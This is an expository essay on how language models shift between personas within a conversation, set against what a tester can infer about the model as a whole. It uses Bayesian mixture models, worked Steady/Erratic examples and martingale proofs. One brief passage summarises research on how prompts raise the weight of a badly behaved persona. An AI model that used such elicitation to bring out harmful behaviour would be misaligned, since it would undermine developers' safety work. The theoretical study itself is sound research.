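# How a language model updates on its own text, and how an observer should update about the model

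## Language models, personas and the two questions

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Suppose a tester asks one of these assistants ten questions in a single conversation, several of them rude or repetitive, and gets ten polite replies. The first question is what the model will write in its eleventh reply, now that the text it is continuing contains ten polite ones. The second is what the tester has learned about the model, including how it will treat other people in later conversations.

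A persona is a character or pattern of behaviour that a language model can express in text, such as a helpful assistant or a sarcastic forum poster. The question about the eleventh reply concerns the persona in this one conversation, while the question about the model concerns which personas it would express over many conversations, and how often. An observer, meaning a developer, tester or user who draws conclusions from the outputs, usually cares more about the model, but a single long transcript is much better evidence about the conversation than about the model.

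### How a model writes a reply

Language models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines such a model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. After "Thank you for your", a model might give "question" a probability of 0.5 and "patience" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs.

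The context is all the text that the model conditions on at a given moment, whoever wrote it. In a chat, it usually includes opening instructions from the developer, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The model's output therefore becomes part of its later input, and the tone of the third reply can affect the fourth. Self-conditioning is this effect of a model's earlier output on what it writes next. It can happen even if the model didn't actually write the earlier replies. Anthropic's *Messages examples*, a guide for programmers who use Claude, notes that programmers can write the assistant's earlier turns themselves.

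Training sets the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a context into probabilities, and they don't change during an ordinary conversation. (Engineers also call these numbers "weights", but they are unrelated to the persona weights described below.) If a rude reply is less probable at the eleventh turn than at the first, the longer context has to account for the difference.

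The network also doesn't store the conversation once it is over. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tells programmers that by default they must send the whole conversation history with every request. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, likewise describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". A fresh conversation starts from the same prompt with none of the earlier output in the context, so the ten polite replies have no influence on it. If a chat product carries over notes from an earlier session, those notes are text in the new context, and the conversation is not fresh in this sense.

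### Bayes' rule and mixtures of personas

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under A than under B.

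An observer knows that one of two invented personas, Steady and Erratic, is writing, and thinks each equally likely. Steady is always polite, while Erratic is polite or rude at random, with equal probability. A polite reply has probability 1 from Steady and 0.5 from Erratic, so seeing one moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of Steady. Each further polite reply doubles the odds again. A single rude reply shows that the writer is Erratic, because Steady never writes one. This asymmetry comes from Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which uses it to argue that chatbots tend to collapse into bad characters.

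A mixture of personas is a source of text that works in two stages: it picks a persona at random, with fixed probabilities, and the chosen persona then does all the writing. Someone who sees the text but not the choice can still work out how probable any next reply is, by averaging over the personas:

$$P(u \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, P(u \mid c, z)$$

Here $u$ is the next reply, $c$ the context and $z$ the persona. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of this form for human dialogue, with an integral in place of the sum because a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals vary continuously. "Predictor" means the language model considered only as a system that gives a probability to each possible next token. The persona weights, $P(z \mid c)$, are the probabilities that an idealised predictor implicitly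 gives to each persona, given the context. The starting weights are their values at the beginning of a conversation, before the model has written anything.

With starting weights of 0.5 for each persona, the figures go like this:

| Polite replies so far | Odds, Steady to Erratic | Weight of Erratic | Chance that the next reply is rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2:1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
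| 3 | 8:1 | 0.11 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 1024:1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Counting gives the same numbers as Bayes' rule. In 1,000 conversations from this mixture, 500 by each persona, an average of 750 will open with a polite reply (all 500 of Steady's and 250 of Erratic's). Of those 750, the second reply will also be polite in 625, or five in six. A program that had learned only this frequency, and contained nothing resembling a list of personas, would predict a rude second reply with probability one in six, as in the table. Any predictor that matches the mixture perfectly must behave as if it applied Bayes' rule to the identity of the writer, however its network arrives at the numbers.

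A small experiment shows a network learning to do this. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without telling it which type of author wrote each one. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and 36% only with type O. A simple linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial internal state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type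 A statements 89% of the time.

Both of the tester's questions have counterparts in this toy example. Someone who reads the first half of one generated article and finds only type A statements can predict the second half fairly well. The same half-article is nearly useless for estimating the split of 31, 33 and 36%, which requires many separate articles.

### The model as a simulator of characters

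Real training text also comes from many authors and from the characters they invented. The simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues took up in 2023, starts from this fact. On this view, a language model is a general device for continuing text. It is not any of the characters in its output, which appear there much as storms appear in a weather simulation.

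According to Shanahan and colleagues, a dialogue system of this kind generates a distribution of characters and narrows it as the dialogue goes on, rather than choosing one character in advance. They compare it to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor with a script, and illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it a series of yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, whereas a human player who had picked an object at the start would have only one answer to give. The exception is a system that writes its choice down in the context, for instance in a private monologue that the user never sees, because its later answers can then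 be based on that text.

Characters work the same way as objects in this account, and Andreas reaches a similar conclusion about authors. His example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next token is "sentient", a good continuation has to suit an author with strange beliefs about root vegetables, although the text had not determined those beliefs one token earlier. Information about the author enters the context gradually and partly by chance.

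People describe this as a model "updating" on who is speaking because the persona weights change with each new piece of text, ideally by the rule a rational person would use to revise a belief. Nardo writes that the model's prior over text-generating processes updates "in a roughly-bayesian way". Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe "back inference" from the observed text to the hidden states of the world that probably produced it. This wording is convenient, and harmless as long as it is only shorthand for a change in probabilities. Shanahan and colleagues expressly decline to claim that the network contains explicit representations of the characters. Since the parameters stay fixed, an "update" lasts only as long as the text that caused it remains in the context.

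The persona is a simplification, and how much it distorts depends on the model. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, a critical essay, describes a model that reviewed nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. A faithful simulation of a truthful person should admit to never having heard of the film. The model wrote a review anyway, presumably because text that begins like a film review nearly always continues like one. This is evidence against the view that the hidden variable is always a person with a fixed character. It is weaker evidence against the mixture formula, where $z$ can also stand for a genre or a type of document. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that capable models simulate only a single author, because what people write depends so heavily on the world around them. They also list quite different pictures of what a language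 model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics.

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers train a base model only to predict text. They make a post-trained model by training a base model further to act as an assistant, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. Nearly everyone who chats with an AI system is using a post-trained model. Shanahan and colleagues, however, discussed only base models, and the argument from the mixture formula fits those best because it requires a system trained only to predict accurately.

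Kang and colleagues argue that the simple picture fails after post-training because the "personality" part of $z$ becomes largely independent of the context, since developers want the same voice in every conversation. They compared base and post-trained versions of seven openly available models, with between 7 and 24 billion parameters, on human dialogue. The base models predicted the human replies about as well as their own, while the post-trained models predicted their own replies very well and the human ones markedly less well. This is good evidence that post-training moves a model away from the distribution of human speakers. It is weaker evidence that the persona weights have stopped responding to context, since a mixture with nearly all of its weight on one persona would give much the same result. Anthropic takes this mixture view in what it calls the persona selection model, where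 post-training refines one particular character, the Assistant. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether prediction is the right framework for models trained on human ratings.

Some evidence suggests that the persona weights still shift. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured surprise on text that a model had written while playing each of three roles. Surprise is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. With the role's own instructions in the context, surprise was low from the first token. With a plain prompt instead, surprise started much higher, then fell towards the level seen with the instructions over the next several dozen tokens. This is what one would expect if the persona weights began on the Assistant and shifted to the role as evidence came in, though the authors call this reading speculative. A model that merely picked up the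 passage's vocabulary and rhythm would probably show a similar decline.

### One transcript, two unknowns

Suppose the tester's assistant is a mixture of Steady and Erratic with starting weights of 0.5 each. After ten polite replies, the chance that the eleventh is rude is about 1 in 2,000. In a fresh conversation with the same model, the chance that the first reply is rude is still 1 in 4. The tester doesn't know the starting weights and learns little about them from the transcript, because this model would produce ten polite replies in a row about half the time.

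Kang and colleagues describe the same situation in simulations of people. If an experimenter gives a model a short list of traits and runs it twice, the two runs may display further traits that contradict each other. Kang and colleagues do not regard this as an error, because the short list fits many people and each run has produced a different one. To keep the person from the first run, the experimenter has to add that person's new traits to the context of the next run.

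The predictor and the observer can both apply Bayes' rule to the same ten replies, but they infer different things. The predictor infers which persona is writing the present text. The observer infers which personas the model can express, and with what starting weights. Confusing the two results leads to errors. Someone who carries the predictor's near-certainty over to the model would conclude from ten polite replies that other users won't meet the rude persona. Someone who carries the observer's doubt about the model into the conversation would conclude that the eleventh reply could easily be rude, because one conversation reveals little about the model.

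## Writing down who is updating, and about what

The statement "After ten polite replies, the rude persona is very unlikely" could describe the model's persona weights or a tester's opinion of the model. The surest way to tell them apart is to write down what is unknown in each calculation.

### The predictor's problem

Write $\pi_z$ for the starting weight of persona $z$, $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ for the replies so far, and $c_n$ for the context after $n$ replies, so that $c_0$ is the starting prompt. For an idealised predictor,

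$$P(u_{n+1} \mid c_n) = \sum_z P(z \mid c_n)\, P(u_{n+1} \mid c_n, z)$$

$$P(z \mid c_n) \propto \pi_z \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(u_i \mid c_{i-1}, z)$$

The top line is the mixture formula again. The line below it gives the persona weights. Each weight is proportional to ($\propto$) the persona's starting weight times the likelihood of the text so far, which is the probability that this persona would have written all of those replies. Dividing each result by the total makes the weights add up to 1. Strictly, the product should run over every token in the context, including the user's. Leaving out the tester's questions doesn't change the weights if those questions are equally probable whichever persona is answering, which the example below assumes.

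*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to explain how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Here $z$ is a "concept", such as the usual layout of a Wikipedia biography, and each example adds weight to the concepts that fit it. *PICLe* (2024), a method for selecting examples that bring out a chosen personality in a model, uses the same equation with personas in place of concepts.

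The equations contain two sets of weights, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, keep them apart in their analysis of how prompts bring out bad behaviour. They split a model into a badly behaved component with starting weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one with starting weight $1-\alpha$. Once there is some text in the context, the weight of the bad component is

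$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_+(\text{text})}{P_-(\text{text})}}$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities that the good and bad components give to that text. A prompt that the bad component would probably write, and the good one almost certainly wouldn't, pushes this fraction towards 1. The number $\alpha$ stays where it was. So "how probable is the bad persona?" already has two answers for the predictor alone, before an observer comes into it.

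According to *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), the formula holds exactly for a network with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, provided that its training sequences came from a process of first picking a source and then sampling text from it. A network with finite training only approximates the formula, and the text of the internet did not come from such a process.

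### The observer's problem

An observer doesn't know the starting weights, doesn't know exactly how each persona behaves, and doesn't know which persona this conversation expresses. Let $M$ stand for a candidate model, meaning one complete guess about the starting weights and the behaviour of every persona. The probability that candidate $M$ would produce the whole transcript is

$$P(u_1, \ldots, u_n \mid M) = \sum_z \pi_z^M \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_M(u_i \mid c_{i-1}, z)$$

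and the observer's new probability for $M$ is proportional to the old one times this sum:

$$P(M \mid u_1, \ldots, u_n) \propto P(M)\, P(u_1, \ldots, u_n \mid M)$$

The predictor's weights come from comparing the terms in the sum with one another. The observer adds up the terms and compares the totals for different candidates. A transcript can make one term a thousand times larger than another and still leave the totals for two candidates close.

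With these probabilities the observer can forecast a rude reply in either place:

$$P(\text{rude next, here}) = \sum_M P(M \mid u_1, \ldots, u_n) \sum_z P_M(z \mid c_n)\, P_M(\text{rude} \mid c_n, z)$$

$$P(\text{rude first, fresh}) = \sum_M P(M \mid u_1, \ldots, u_n) \sum_z \pi_z^M\, P_M(\text{rude} \mid c_0, z)$$

The observer's opinion of the candidates is the same in both lines. Only the inner sum differs, using the current persona weights for this conversation and the starting weights for a fresh one.

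An observer can work out which persona a conversation expresses by calculating as if the model had picked one at the outset, even if, on the simulator view, it made no such choice. A model that weights the personas correctly at each reply produces each transcript exactly as often as one that picks a persona first, as in the earlier count of 1,000 conversations.

| | Predictor | Observer |
|---|---|---|
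| What is uncertain | Which persona is writing this text | The starting weights, how each persona behaves, and which persona this conversation expresses |
| Prior | The starting weights, which come from training and the opening prompt | The observer's beliefs about the model before reading the transcript |
| What counts as evidence | All the text in the context, whoever wrote it | The model's outputs, the prompts that led to them, and how someone selected the transcripts |
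| What survives into a new conversation | Nothing: the weights return to their starting values | Whatever the observer learned about starting weights and persona behaviour, but not the identity of the old conversation's persona |
| What would make the probability wrong | A writer unlike any persona in the mixture, or a network that follows the formula only roughly | A true model that is not among the candidates, a poor prior, or a selective sample of transcripts |

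The predictor's only evidence is text. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "observation conditional", meaning that a prompt can establish that certain words appeared, but not that they are true. If the developer's instructions read "You are always polite", the predictor conditions on the fact that this sentence appears. People write that sentence about polite assistants and also about assistants who are about to misbehave. An observer may also know that the developer wrote the sentence, why they wrote it, and what happened in last week's tests.

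Observers with technical access can sometimes learn more about a model than they could from reading its replies. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say certain things, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly instead of sampling an answer. An observer who could read the probability of a rude first reply this way would learn it without holding any conversations. Most users, and many outside testers, see only the sampled text.

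Xie and colleagues assume, among other things, that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is in the mixture. The predictor's probabilities can be wrong if either assumption fails. Prompts are also unusual compared with the training data (a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi"), but Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still become as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the unusual format takes away. If the right concept is missing, applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the error, because the weights still add up to 1 and concentrate on whichever available concept fits least badly. An observer comparing two candidate models has the same problem when neither is right.

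### Ten polite replies from Model X or Model Y

The running example now needs two candidate models. Both mix the always-polite Steady with Erratic, whose replies are polite or rude with equal probability. Model X gives Erratic a starting weight of 0.5, and Model Y gives it 0.02.

Steady and Erratic could be two versions of the same Assistant character. In the persona selection model, Anthropic's account of its assistants, post-training leaves a distribution over versions of this character, and the text of a conversation conditions that distribution further. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say in *The Persona Selection Model* that they are "overall unsure" how complete this account is, so the example should not be read as a description of any actual product.

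The observer knows how both personas behave and both sets of starting weights. The observer doesn't know whether X or Y is running, and starts at even odds. The assistant then gives ten polite replies in one conversation.

Suppose that X, the even mixture from the earlier table, is running. In that table, ten polite replies moved the odds to 1024:1 in favour of Steady, because Erratic has only a 1/1024 chance of writing them. The weight on Erratic is therefore 1/1025, or about 0.001.

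If Y is running instead, the weight on Erratic is down to about 1 in 50,000. Either way, this conversation almost certainly belongs to Steady.

To judge between the models, the observer needs the total probability that each gives to ten polite replies:

$$P(\text{ten polite} \mid X) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.5005$$

$$P(\text{ten polite} \mid Y) = 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.9800$$

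$$P(X \mid \text{ten polite}) = \frac{0.5005}{0.5005 + 0.9800} \approx 0.34$$

Inside X, the weight on Erratic has fallen by a factor of about 500. The observer's probability for X has fallen from a half to a third.

If X is running, the next reply is rude with probability 1/2050 (the weight on Erratic, halved), and a fresh conversation opens with a rude reply with probability 0.25. For Y the corresponding figures are about 0.00001 and 0.01. The observer averages over the two models:

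$$P(\text{rude next, here}) \approx 0.34 \times 0.0005 + 0.66 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.0002$$

$$P(\text{rude first, fresh}) \approx 0.34 \times 0.25 + 0.66 \times 0.01 \approx 0.09$$

Before the first reply, both forecasts stood at 0.13. They come apart as the polite replies mount up:

| Polite replies so far | Weight on Erratic, if X is running | Observer's probability for X | Next reply here is rude | First reply of a fresh conversation is rude |
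|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.0002 | 0.091 |
| 100 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.34 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.091 |

Ninety more polite replies make no visible difference to the last column, because by the tenth reply the observer is already confident that Steady is writing. X produces a conversation by Steady half of the time and Y does so 98% of the time, and further politeness from Steady gives no more evidence about whether X or Y is running. The observer's probability for X never drops below 0.5/1.48, or about 0.338, however long the conversation stays polite.

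Baker and colleagues faced a version of the observer's problem with small networks whose true starting distribution they knew. In the simplest case, each hidden source was a set of token frequencies. They let the network write 2,000 tokens with no prompt, then counted the tokens to see which frequencies that run had settled on. Each whole run gave them one draw from the starting distribution, so they made 5,000 runs to map it.

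The figure of 0.09 also depends on the observer's prior. Someone who started at nine to one in favour of Y, perhaps because earlier models from the same developer behaved well, would end with a probability of about 0.05 for X and 0.02 for a rude opening in a fresh conversation. Both observers have reasoned correctly from the same ten replies. They agree that the eleventh reply is very unlikely to be rude, but their estimates for a fresh conversation differ by a factor of about four.

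The example makes the observer's task easier by specifying how Erratic behaves. Suppose instead that the less reliable persona were rude in only one reply out of a hundred, and still had a starting weight of 0.5. It would produce ten polite replies in a row about 90% of the time, so its weight would fall only to 0.47. The chance of a rude eleventh reply would be about 0.005, ten times the figure for X. To be nearly certain about the present conversation, the observer must therefore also assume that the bad persona would have been rude by now.

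### When the two calculations agree

Suppose the observer knows for certain that X is running. The sum over candidate models then has a single term with probability 1, and the observer's forecast for this conversation reduces to the predictor's own formula. The observer and the predictor both assign a probability of 1/2050 to a rude eleventh reply. For the numbers to match, the observer must know the model exactly, see everything in the context (including any hidden instructions or private reasoning), and ask only about this conversation.

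People usually meet this special case first, because explanations of the idea tend to begin by stipulating the mixture. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* assumes that the chatbot starts as a blend of a well-behaved character and its opposite, then follows what happens to the blend. Because the model is stipulated, the reader has nothing left to learn about it. The only updating in the argument is the predictor's, so $P(z \mid c)$ can stand for both the model's persona weights and the reader's own opinion.

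The confusion also tends to do little harm within a single conversation. In the running example, the chance of a rude eleventh reply is 0.0005 if X is running, 0.00001 if Y is, and 0.0002 for an observer who doesn't know which. All three are close to zero, so a tester who mixed them up would still make good predictions for the rest of the conversation. The mistake matters only when the tester uses the number elsewhere, such as for the first reply to the next user, where 0.0002 is too low by a factor of more than 500.

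### What the weights refer to

The persona weights describe a network's behaviour and need not be stored inside it, because a network can match a mixture of personas without containing a list of them. This is why Xie and colleagues call the inference "implicit". *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) observes that the usual definition of in-context learning covers only the final predictions. It proposes adding an "extra knob" so that in-context learning can serve as a true Bayesian method, with the prior as a separate component.

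The weights also depend on how we divide up the behaviour. Wolf and colleagues point out that any language model can be written as a mixture, for instance by source of training text, and that the parts can then be grouped into two in whatever way suits the question. Model X can also be described as a single persona. After $n$ polite replies, this persona is rude with probability $0.5/(2^n+1)$, and once it has been rude, each later reply is polite or rude with equal probability. This description gives every possible transcript the same probability as X does, so no amount of sampling could decide between the two. The single persona becomes less likely to be rude the longer it stays polite, but there is no weight on Erratic that falls from 0.5 to 1/1025.

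Stricter rules about what counts as a persona remove some of this freedom. If every persona must keep the same habits at each turn, whatever it has already written, and replies are simply polite or rude, then de Finetti's theorem, a classical result in probability, allows only one set of starting weights. But real characters change with what has happened in a conversation, and there is no agreed rule for them. According to a July 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers seek donations, AI safety researchers lack a formal definition of "persona" and a specific theory of how models represent and apply personas.

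The inside of a network is still relevant. Andreas could read an author's type from the internal state of his small model, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports something similar for personas in a pretrained language model. Each prompt was a list of first-person statements by one persona. The researchers described the network's internal state as a blend of directions, one for each persona, and the matching persona's share averaged 0.96 by the end of the list. This is decent evidence that the network carries a quantity that behaves rather like a persona weight. It doesn't show that the quantity equals the correct weight, because a pretrained model has, in the paper's words, "no known prior over personas and no oracle posterior" to compare it with.

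An observer can avoid much of this difficulty by making claims about behaviour. "Erratic has a starting weight of 0.5" means little until someone defines Erratic and lists the other personas. "A quarter of fresh conversations open with a rude reply" is true of Model X under either description, and a tester can check it by starting new conversations and counting the rude first replies.

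## What a predictor's own samples do to its persona weights

The comparison of Models X and Y took ten polite replies as given, but the model drew those replies from its own probabilities and could have drawn others. Each reply is evidence about who is writing, so the persona weights change during a conversation, often by a lot. For an exact mixture predictor, however, each weight's average over the replies it might write next equals its current value, so conditioning on its own output does not, on average, shift it towards any particular persona.

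### One reply from Model X

The first reply from Model X, the even mixture of Steady and Erratic, is polite with probability 0.75 and rude with probability 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the new weight on Erratic in each case:

| First reply | Probability | New weight on Erratic | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.75 | (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.75 = 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Rude | 0.25 | (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 1 | 0.25 |

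The last column adds up to 0.5, Erratic's weight before the reply. A polite reply is likely and lowers the weight a little, while a rude reply is unlikely and raises it a lot.

The expected weight also stays the same at the next step. After one polite reply, the next has a 1/6 chance of being rude, which would raise the weight from 1/3 to 1, and a 5/6 chance of being polite, which would lower it to 1/5. The average is (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 1/5) = 1/3.

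### The proof

Write $w_n(z)$ for the weight $P(z \mid c_n)$ of persona $z$ after $n$ replies. When the model adds a reply $u$, Bayes' rule gives

$$w_{n+1}(z) = w_n(z)\,\frac{P(u \mid c_n, z)}{P(u \mid c_n)}$$

The model writes $u$ with probability $P(u \mid c_n)$. To find the expected new weight, multiply each possible result by that probability and add up:

$$E[w_{n+1}(z) \mid c_n] = \sum_u P(u \mid c_n)\, w_n(z)\,\frac{P(u \mid c_n, z)}{P(u \mid c_n)} = w_n(z) \sum_u P(u \mid c_n, z) = w_n(z)$$

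The probability of drawing $u$ cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule, leaving the sum of persona $z$'s probabilities over all possible replies, which is 1.

The weight is a martingale, meaning that it changes at random but its expected next value always equals its present value. Applying this result repeatedly shows that the expected weight after a hundred more replies still equals the present weight. The proof also works if $u$ is a single token.

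The proof doesn't require a persona to keep the same habits throughout. If Erratic became ruder as the conversation went on, its weight would still be a martingale, provided that the predictor allowed for the change. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, define a stricter "martingale property" for the predictions themselves: given the text so far, an item several places ahead must have the same distribution as the next item. Model X has this property because its personas have fixed habits. From the starting prompt, the chance of rudeness is 0.25 for both the first reply and the hundredth. If a persona were polite for fifty replies and rude from then on, the two forecasts would differ, although no persona's weight would drift on average.

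### Drawing the persona first

The formula for the weights also proves an earlier claim, that a predictor working reply by reply produces each transcript exactly as often as a procedure that draws the persona first. Let $L_n$ be the probability that the persona-first procedure produces the replies $u_1, \ldots, u_n$:

$$L_n = \sum_z \pi_z \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(u_i \mid c_{i-1}, z), \qquad L_0 = 1$$

Substituting the persona weights into the mixture formula shows that a predictor working reply by reply gives $u_i$ the probability $L_i / L_{i-1}$. The probability of the whole text is then

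$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} \times \frac{L_2}{L_1} \times \cdots \times \frac{L_n}{L_{n-1}} = L_n$$

Everything between the first denominator and the last numerator cancels, so the two procedures give every text the same probability. For example, the probability of two polite replies from Model X is 3/4 × 5/6 = 0.625 when calculated reply by reply, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 when the persona is drawn first.

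In *Shaking the foundations*, a paper about using sequence models to choose actions, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note the same equivalence for a single action. They recommend drawing the hidden variable first because the sum over all its values can be too large to compute.

The equivalence concerns finished texts. Regenerating a reply can still bring out a different persona, as in the game of twenty questions, but no statistic computed over a large set of complete conversations could distinguish the two procedures. We can therefore treat each conversation as the work of one author, which makes the long-run behaviour of the weights much easier to work out.

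### Where the weights end up

A persona weight can't leave the range from 0 to 1. By a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob, a martingale confined to such a range settles down to some limit with probability 1. To find the limit, suppose that a persona $z$, drawn first, is writing, and compare it with a rival $z'$. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study this problem with theories about the world in place of personas. When the observations are independent draws from the true theory, the logarithm of its odds against a rival rises at each step by an average of

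$$D(z \,\|\, z') = \sum_u P(u \mid z) \log \frac{P(u \mid z)}{P(u \mid z')}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is positive unless the two distributions are identical. So the odds in favour of the persona that is writing grow without limit, and its weight tends to 1. Since the first draw picks persona $z$ with probability $\pi_z$, the weight of $z$ tends to 1 with that probability. In Model X, the weight of Erratic tends to 1 in half of all conversations, and the weight of Steady tends to 1 in the other half.

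How fast this happens depends on how different the personas are. Steady needs ten replies to reach odds of about 1,000 to 1 against Erratic, but it would need nearly 700 to reach the same odds against a persona that is rude in one reply out of a hundred.

For the weights to approach 0 or 1, the personas must also keep making different predictions. Bengio and colleagues construct two theories that disagree about the first observation and agree about all later ones. The weights change once and then stay fixed somewhere between 0 and 1. The observer's probability for X levelled off at about 0.34 in a long polite conversation for much the same reason. A rude reply would raise it to 0.96, and later replies would not change it.

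Ville's inequality limits how often an improbable persona can take over, even temporarily. If a martingale is never negative and starts at $w$, the probability that it ever reaches a level $a$ above $w$ is at most $w/a$. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the inequality to work that Jean Ville published in 1939. To see why it holds, suppose we follow many conversations and stop each one if the weight reaches $a$. Stopping doesn't change the average weight, which is still $w$. The share $p$ of conversations that reach $a$ contributes at least $p \times a$ to that average, so $p \times a$ can't exceed $w$.

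In Model Y, where Erratic's weight starts at 0.02, the probability that it ever reaches 0.9 is therefore at most 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022. This bound holds however long the conversation runs and however often someone checks the weight. The exact probability is 0.02, because Erratic's weight can reach 0.9 only through a rude reply, and if Erratic is writing, it will eventually produce one.

The gap between 0.022 and 0.02 comes entirely from overshoot, the amount by which the process jumps past the level. A rude reply takes the weight straight to 1, past 0.9. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Lv and colleagues, 2026) splits the slack in Ville's inequality into separate terms, one of which is overshoot. Even with a bound this small, about 20,000 in a million conversations with Model Y would settle on Erratic.

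### Why a single run looks like growing conviction

The weight on Erratic is constant on average across conversations with Model X, but within a single conversation it usually appears to follow a trend. In half of conversations it falls from 0.5 to 0.33, 0.2, 0.11 and on towards zero, and in the other half it jumps to 1 and stays there. Plotting more replies from the same conversation won't reveal the constant average.

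Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that correct updating produces such paths. They measure uncertainty as $w(1-w)$, which is greatest at $w = 0.5$ and zero when $w$ is 0 or 1, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in $w$. For any process that updates by Bayes' rule on text from the distribution it assumes, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In Model X, uncertainty starts at 0.25. After one reply it is 2/9 if the reply was polite and zero if it was rude, an average of 1/6, so the expected fall is 1/12. The expected movement is 0.75 × (1/6)² + 0.25 × (1/2)², which is also 1/12. The weights can't keep moving unless uncertainty falls on average, but nobody can predict the direction of movement from the starting prompt.

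The average does drift if we look only at conversations that one persona writes. When Erratic is writing, the first reply is polite or rude with equal probability, so the expected weight on Erratic after it is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2/3. When Steady is writing, the reply is certainly polite and the weight falls to 1/3. The gap widens with each reply:

| Replies so far | Expected weight on Erratic when Erratic writes | When Steady writes | Over all conversations |
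|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, illustrate this difference with two people. Alice doesn't know the true state and expects her probability for any state to stay the same on average. Carroll knows the true state and expects Alice's probability for it to rise. For Model X, Alice has only the context, while Carroll has also learned who is writing. Anyone who selects transcripts for rudeness and then finds that the weight on Erratic rises in them has put themselves in Carroll's position.

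The same distinction applies to the observer comparing X with Y. If X is running, the expected value of Erratic's weight after one reply is still 0.5. The observer's probability for X also started at 0.5, but its expected value after the reply is 0.56, because the observer's forecasts mix X and Y while the replies come only from X.

The expected weight of a group of personas can fall even when one of its members is writing. In an example adapted from Hart and Rinott, three equally weighted personas are rude in 3/8, 3/4 and 1/2 of their replies. The two ruder personas have a combined weight of 0.667. If the persona that is rude half the time writes one reply, the pair's expected combined weight falls slightly, to 0.657. An argument about "bad personas" as a class therefore can't assume that a bad author always raises the class's expected weight.

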